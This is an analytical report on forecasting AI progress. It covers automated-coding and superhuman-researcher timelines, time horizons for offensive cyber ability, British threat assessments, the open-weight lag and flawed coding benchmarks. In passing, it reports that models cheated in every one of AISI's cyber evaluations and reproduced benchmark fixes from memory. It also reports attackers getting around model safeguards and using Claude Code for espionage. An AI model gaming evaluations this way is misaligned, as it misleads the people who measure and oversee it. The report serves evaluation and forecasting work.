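Counting from August 2026, the calculation puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. Kokotajlo chose the inputs after weighing widely differing estimates. The next table changes one input at a time, using other figures he and his colleagues cite.

| Input changed | Origin of the figure | Automated Coder |
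|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today: 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Uplift today: 1.7 | The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| Uplift today: 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months | Anthropic surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed: 32 | Median of the full AI Futures Model | September 2028 |

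The choice of end point affects the forecast date far less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon in 2025 ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is almost 14 doublings, or about five years at 4.5 months per doubling.

The starting point matters more, especially if it is low. An uplift of 1.04 means that AI contributes only 0.04, which must double more than four times to reach Kokotajlo's starting point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR believed its study had understated the benefit. The forecasters also expected Anthropic's staff to overestimate how much AI helped them. If that bias is constant across surveys, it would distort the growth rate less than the level, but nobody has shown that it is.

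In the full model, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) shrinks as the Automated Coder gets closer. The forecasters can also use revenue to set the end point. They relate the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder. Each forecaster weighted the horizon, uplift and revenue methods and then adjusted the combined result by judgement.

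### How the medians moved

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

(The April update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032.) Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August.

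All three put their 10th percentile for the Automated Coder's arrival at mid-2027 or earlier. Their 90th percentiles differed much more, with Kokotajlo's 40 years earlier than Lifland's. Lifland set his dates later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

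Kokotajlo's forecast is a month earlier than his model's because of a separate check that compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated the pace at 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. At that pace, the scenario's progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

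The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and some had been assuming there would be none. Part of Lifland's or Kokotajlo's shift between April and August could therefore reflect a change in the question.

### The November 2026 update

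Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts by much more. All of them now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, whereas Lifland's August median for the easier milestone, the Automated Coder, had been January 2030. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

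The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Speeding up overall progress that much also takes more than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power too.

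They tried several simple extrapolations, and a version of the full model adjusted to fit METR's estimate:

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
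| Uplift per ECI point | The growing amount of uplift that each point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself without more chips | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the December date comes from taking the staff's reports at face value, while the July date comes from assuming that AI did no meaningful research work a year ago and that the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain itself.

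The forecasters ran the full model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for automated coding in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs they had kept.

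Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and only its inputs were off. But a model that gives an outcome less than a 4% chance may itself be wrong, in which case the surviving runs are unusual ones that happened to match one number. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. However, the models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which suggests their research taste was still weaker.

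Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also noted that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and that most of the simple methods ignore further speed-ups from automation, which would make the forecast dates earlier. They reached no firm conclusion about why their August model had been wrong.

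Their starting figure is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A filter set to 1.3 instead of 1.7 would keep different runs, probably with later dates.

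In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

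### Objections to the models

Each of these forecasts still depends on a guess about what level of ability is enough. In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not know whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Switching to uplift is a good answer to this problem, since an uplift of 20 has a plain meaning and a moderate error in it shifts the forecast by only a few months. But the uplift data are weaker, because they come largely from asking people how much faster they feel they work, while METR measures horizons with the same tasks for every model.

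The shape of the curve is harder to defend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing one input to the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input controls whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the input precisely.

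The theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which a plain exponential never reaches. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us when growth will start to exceed an exponential. The argument is also much stronger for very long tasks. An AI that can manage a 100-year project probably needs little more ability to manage a 1,000-year one, while going from one day to ten could require a lot more.

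The data so far fit a single increase in the growth rate better than continuous acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, had sped up, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. The horizon's doubling time therefore seems to have shortened once, apparently when companies introduced reasoning models. Kokotajlo had leaned towards a similar explanation in December.

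There is also evidence against the latest forecast dates for automated coding. Suppose AI barely sped up researchers before 2025 but made them 1.6 times as fast by the start of 2026. If people still have to do every task that AI can't, AI has taken over 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of the work. A rise from almost nothing to more than a third in about a year is hard to reconcile with coding not being fully automated until 2049.

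A third objection is that coding may not be what holds research back. FutureSearch's estimates in 2025 were an early form of it. The AI Futures Model now includes limited computing power for experiments, but it has no separate limit on training data, and Halstead thought that AI's poor judgement about what is true, or its failure to do what its users want, might become the bottleneck even for coding. Kwa's model is a useful test of how much this matters because it is deliberately conservative. It has 8 inputs instead of 33, and AI in it never automates all of AI research. If AI has automated a share f of the tasks and does them almost instantly, people still have to do the rest, so

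uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks gives an uplift of 2, and automating 95% gives an uplift of 20. Kwa's median date for 99% automation, which gives an uplift of 100, is 2032. He spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, and he called its inputs educated guesses. Still, the result suggests that such bottlenecks would delay automation by years, not decades. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

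Kwa's model can also be used to check Kokotajlo's doubling time. From the formula above, uplift − 1 equals f ÷ (1 − f). In the model, f follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows, so f ÷ (1 − f) grows exponentially as long as effective compute does, as the uplift calculation assumes. Kwa's software efficiency grows 5 times a year and computing power 2.6 times, so effective compute grows 13 times. With his range for how readily that turns into automation, (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 to 14 months at the pace of early 2026. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end, though his figure is for coding, which AI is probably automating faster than the rest of research.

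In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods had given him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence for the date, because the required horizon and the required revenue are very different things to guess, and a large error in one would probably have made the dates differ. But one person made all the guesses, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The three methods also share a single simulation of chips, staff and software research, and differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, so an error in the simulation would shift all three dates together.

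The November methods also overlap, because labour uplift, automation levels and the filtered model all rely on evidence from Anthropic. If AI speeds up work more there than elsewhere, or if Anthropic's staff are unusually enthusiastic about it, all three dates will be too early for the industry as a whole. They could still be right for Anthropic, which may be the first company to automate coding. FutureSearch's forecast was a more independent check, since different people applied the same method, and in 2025 their median was four years later than Lifland's.

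## Forecasting offensive cyber ability

Few forecasts of hacking ability give a distribution of dates for a defined milestone, as the AI Futures Project does for coding. Some researchers measure the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete and fit a curve to the results, but most don't say which point on the curve would be dangerous. Intelligence analysts instead name a dangerous development, such as the routine use of AI by hostile states, and judge how likely it is by a certain year, partly from secret evidence.

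### From Peters to Lyptus Research

In mid-2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project himself, applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive security. He tested nine models on 552 tasks from five sets. The tasks ranged from single commands that an expert types in about a second to a contest puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. He estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019 and that the best models had reached six minutes.

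METR's figure for software at the time was about an hour, roughly ten times as long. Much of the gap may come from the human completion times, because times that are too short make the horizon too short. Only 40 of the tasks had times from real competitors, and those were the winning times of some of the world's best teams, who are probably much faster than METR's contractors. Peters estimated most of the other times with the help of AI, because he is not a security professional. Hacking may also be harder for AI than programming is. One wrong step can ruin an attack and leave few clues about the cause, while a programmer usually has more chances to find and fix a mistake.

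Each model had one try per task, so the results depended heavily on chance. OpenAI's small o4-mini scored slightly higher than larger models, and Peters thought luck was the most likely reason. He was also nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. If newer models were trained on more published solutions than older ones, the trend would overstate how fast ability grew.

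Peters wrote that at this pace the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. His own figures give a shorter wait. For a working week of 40 hours,

5 months × log₂(40 hours ÷ 6 minutes) = 5 × log₂ 400 ≈ 43 months

and for a calendar week of 168 hours the answer is 54 months. A little over five years is what a working week would take at METR's seven-month doubling time.

In November 2025 Peters and Jack Payne announced an extension. They planned to add flaws in real software, because all the data on longer tasks had come from capture-the-flag contests. They also wanted to run each task several times and get time estimates from a professional. Peters saw the horizon mainly as a figure that policymakers could understand, and did not present it as a judgment about risk.

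According to Peters's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, the grants that funded his move into AI safety also led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. The group's own study, published in 2026, used seven task sets, the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. Ten security professionals informed the time estimates for its 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It puts the 50% horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, at just over three hours, above both trend lines.

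Lyptus's long-run doubling time is almost twice as long as Peters's, although both studies use METR's method and start with GPT-2. The difference probably comes from the estimates for the weakest models. Extending Peters's trend line back from six minutes in mid-2025 to GPT-2's release in November 2019 takes about 13 halvings and gives a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, far below the shortest task in his collection. Lyptus estimated GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. When a model fails nearly every task, its horizon is hard to estimate and a small change in the tasks can move the estimate a long way, so the rates since 2024 are more trustworthy.

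The levels in the two studies are also hard to combine. Going from six minutes to three hours in eight months would take five doublings, or one every seven weeks. At Lyptus's recent rate, six minutes would have grown to about 16 minutes in that time. Most of the difference must come from the new tasks, the new time estimates and the models' larger budgets.

Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens per task lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, an increase that takes ten months on the trend since 2024. The comparison favors the larger budget because Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, as AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes. The model might have solved some of them on a second attempt with the old budget. Lyptus's researchers took the result as a sign that they were underestimating the rate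 of progress. This follows only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, which other testers have found to be the case.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates

Those testers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on the 80% horizon, whereas the Lyptus study used the 50% horizon. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

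| Estimate | Models since | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 2019 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

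AISI regards the drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If the November estimate included earlier data, the later start may explain some of the drop, since METR's doubling time also depends heavily on the starting year.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too easy to show which. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI therefore could not measure either model's time horizon precisely, just as METR could not for Claude Opus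 4.6.

Long tasks are probably scarce because timing even one expert on such a task takes at least a full working day. AISI has only a few human times for these six. A larger set might be easier or harder for AI, which would raise or lower the horizons of the best models.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks and thinks even more would help. The low limit keeps results comparable over the years. Without it, the newest models also succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit makes the horizons understate what models can do, especially for recent models, which benefit most from extra tokens. It therefore probably hides some of the growth too. A later post on AISI's *Blog* reports that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

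AISI also tested how much its February estimate depends on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, which is 7.2 doublings short of a 40-hour week. The horizon would reach 40 hours in March 2028 if it doubled every 4.1 months, and in September 2028 if it doubled every 5.0 months. The November estimate of eight months would have put the date at July 2030. The choice of which model to leave out therefore changes the date by at most six months, far less than AISI's revision between November and February. The test cannot reveal an error that affects every model, such as a bad set of long tasks.

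For these reasons AISI presents its curve as a simple summary of past results, not a prediction. AISI says its evidence cannot show how the pace will change, when AI will reach a particular level of danger, or how well it would do against defended systems. This caution proved justified within about two months, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the February curve. If that jump reflects real ability, the 2028 dates are already too late.

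The rate has some outside support. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two figures are not independent, because both teams test many of the same models and hacking requires coding skill. But the teams used different tasks and human completion times, so it is less likely that either rate is an accident of the tasks chosen. Cheating is a problem for both. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so measured success rates depend partly on how well testers detect it.

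### Three British assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) relies on expert judgement. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic research and information from industry. They have published three assessments of how AI will change the cyber threat, each covering about two years. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the period to 2025. The second came out in May 2025 and covered the period to 2027. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in late 2026 and covers the period to 2028.

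The table compares the NCSC's main judgements for the three periods. The judgements for 2028 come from news reports of its Annual Review of 3 November 2026.

| | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in general | Almost certainly more of them, with greater impact | Almost certainly more frequent and intense | Highly likely to grow in scale and efficiency |
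| Methods | Better versions of existing ones | Highly likely better versions of existing ones, not new ones | More likely existing ones than brand-new vulnerabilities |
| States | The most capable are almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced operations | Only the most capable can use AI's full potential in the near term | China, Russia and others highly likely to use AI routinely |
| Criminals | AI likely to add to the ransomware threat | Criminal use of AI highly likely to increase | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure |

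The judgement about methods has barely changed in almost three years. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Burrows, 2026) contains the latest version. Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, used the same idea to explain why he expected an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. According to *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026), attackers can now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, on a once unimaginable scale.

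The NCSC changed its mind about where AI would help attackers most. In 2024 it rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers in five kinds of activity. It gave the top rating only to low-skilled attackers tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. For moving through a network after a break-in, it expected minimal help for skilled attackers and none for novices. By May 2025 the NCSC thought the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. It said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

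The analysts also became more inclined to expect surprises. The 2024 assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and warned that one could have large effects on malware and the discovery of zero-days. The 2025 assessment drops that assumption and says that "technical surprise is likely". This makes the forecast more useful to someone who has to prepare for the worst, but harder to score, because readers can no longer argue over whether a stated condition held.

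The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 forecasts both use the word "unlikely", but for different events, so comparing only the probability terms would be misleading. In 2024 the NCSC called "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations unlikely before 2025. In 2025 it called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, a much more ambitious task for AI.

The NCSC first judged it "likely" that AI would add to the global ransomware threat, and later "highly likely" that critical infrastructure would be attacked with AI-powered malware. The second event is much narrower, which would normally make it less probable, so the NCSC's analysts must have become a good deal more worried in between. The newer judgement is also easier to check, because an investigator could in principle establish whether such an attack took place.

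The broader judgements are hard to check. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. But recorded attacks can also increase because more criminals take part or victims report more of them. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, and that most successful attacks used familiar methods such as stolen credentials and known flaws. If AI mostly improves familiar methods, as the NCSC expects, its contribution will be hard to see in figures like these.

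Expert judgement covers matters that no benchmark can measure, such as a state's intentions. The Next Web reports the NCSC's view that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and "highly likely" intends to do so. The threat also depends on which systems a country has left exposed, and the NCSC knows more about that than someone testing models does.

But the assessments are infrequent. About 15 months separate the first two, and about 18 months the last two. At AISI's February rate, the horizon grows roughly 14-fold in 18 months. The NCSC can react faster in other ways. On 1 December 2026, four weeks after the Annual Review, it announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" because two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. As this announcement shows, AISI's results help shape the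 NCSC's judgement, so agreement between that judgement and AISI's trend is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The open-weight lag

The best hacking models have so far been closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do. To forecast when similar ability will be available outside such services, researchers use the open-weight lag. They take an open-weight model, find a closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

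In July 2026 AISI published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 short tasks and a simulated corporate network.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
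| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | none; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network falls outside that range, so the figure describes the best open model, not open models in general. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has so few networks. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months falls within the range but comes from one model, GLM-5.

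A lag in months can be converted into a gap in ability. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an open model that is 4 to 7 months behind. Lyptus's estimate of the lag equals its estimate of the doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5 should have about half the horizon of the best closed model. If closed models start improving faster, the same lag will mean a larger gap.

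Adding the lag to a closed model's release date gives a forecast of when open models will match it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would match them between August and November 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, they would do so between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns against this step because its comparison covers closed models only up to February, and open developers may not be able to repeat the jump that came in April. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release the weights, still trailed the leading closed US models on cyber ability.

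The lag also doesn't account for price, which matters to a defender. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in price. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could afford about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts might make up for some of that model's weakness, but not if it always gets stuck at the same point.

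The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests, and a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An open model therefore gives an attacker more freedom than an equally able closed one. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be a little shorter.

Other omissions make the lag a poor guide to when attackers first get an ability. Some attackers use closed models instead of waiting for open weights. In November 2025, as Peters recounts, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a tool built on a closed model, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. The NCSC judged in 2025 that skilled criminals would "highly likely" work on getting around the safeguards of available models and sell the result as a service. Their customers would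 need neither an open model nor much skill. The lag also starts at a closed model's release, but its developer, or anyone who stole it before then, would have had the ability earlier.

On the other hand, people need time to put a new model to use. A criminal group has to obtain computing power, build a scaffold and learn what the model is good for. How long that takes probably depends on skill, and AI is lowering the skill required, as the title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Defenders without that access have less time than the lag implies.

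### Harm, and the balance between attack and defence

None of these forecasts gives a date for a defined amount of harm. One that did might state the probability that, by the end of 2028, an attack run mainly by AI cuts off power to half a million people. According to the NCSC, the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid could have cut off power to that many people if it had succeeded. The NCSC's ransomware forecast names an event but sets no minimum size for it, so either a few locked office computers at a small water company or a week without water in a large city might fulfil it.

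A forecaster would need to know three more things to get from a time horizon to such a date: how many attackers will use the model, how many of their targets have weaknesses it can exploit, and how often defenders will stop it. AISI's simulated networks have lacked active defenders. RAND argues that tests should include them, and AISI plans to add active defences. Until testers have results against active defenders, a horizon of a week on undefended systems could mean a great deal of damage or very little.

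The balance between attack and defence is even harder to forecast, because the same ability helps both sides. A model that finds a flaw is as useful to the company that wants to fix it as to the criminal who wants to exploit it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments from the literature for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. These counts don't show which side will gain more, since one strong effect may outweigh several weak ones.

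The NCSC has not settled this question either. In 2024 it expected defensive uses of AI to offset some of the threat, but said that working out how much would take more research. In its 2025 judgement about critical systems, it assumed that defences would lag or stay the same, so the judgement does not cover the case in which they improve. Peters suggested comparing horizons for attack and defence as a possible next project. That would be an improvement, but it would still measure only what the models can do, and the outcome also depends on how quickly people install fixes.

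That speed varies from one organisation to another. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and thought it "almost certain" that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large number that do not. A bank with its own security team may become safer while a hospital with ageing equipment becomes easier to attack.

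## Testing with fixed benchmarks

METR and AISI calculate time horizons from fixed sets of tasks, and AI companies publish scores on similar sets with each new model. A score is usually the share of the tasks that one model completed with a particular scaffold and budget. It can settle a forecast about the benchmark itself, such as when AI will saturate RE-Bench. It is evidence of a wider ability only if the tasks resemble the real work and the model solved them by skill.

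### Real bugs and hidden tests

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already resolved, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen, and the changed code has to pass them all. One set, which fails on the old code, checks that the issue is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

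Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It released them in August 2024 in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Epoch AI notes that they are mostly simple bugs in a few well-known projects. R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the developers' own documents in June 2026:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
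|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% |

OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on Verified in February, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests accepted only code with a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

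Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, no model lacking that knowledge could score above 84%. Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a project's developers would have called a function. But OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so a score of 95% probably reflects memory as well as skill.

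OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

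Some broken tasks don't lower the score, because their tests are so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The human reviewers considered 34.1% of the benchmark broken, and for 9.4% of the benchmark their most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient. If the remaining 24.7% were all impossible, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 75%, which is again below the best score achieved.

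By September 2026 OpenAI was using newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, includes these scores:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

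Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on DeepSWE and last on the other two. Forecasters who predict that AI will reach some level "on coding benchmarks" therefore need to say which benchmark they mean.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A company that replaced its programmers with AI would need code it could keep building on, and tests check little of what makes that possible. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference between passing the tests and meeting maintainers' standards. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

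The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the bug.

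METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. OpenAI told Astra to aim for "clean, mergeable code" when it ran FrontierCode.

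METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had failed a good change. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests fail good changes more often on the hardest tasks. If so, METR's method made the models look slightly worse than they were.

If the gap between test scores and acceptance stays the same size, a forecaster can extend the benchmark's trend and add a delay, but if the gap widens, the trend itself is too steep. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

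### Hacking puzzles and known flaws

Success is easier to define in hacking. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent either produces the hidden string or doesn't, and the tidiness of its code doesn't affect the result. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, has 40 such tasks from four contests. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Mythos Preview, which solved every one at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model).

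OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the company's own capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench among the tests it has retired because they were saturated. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, as Constantin reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026).

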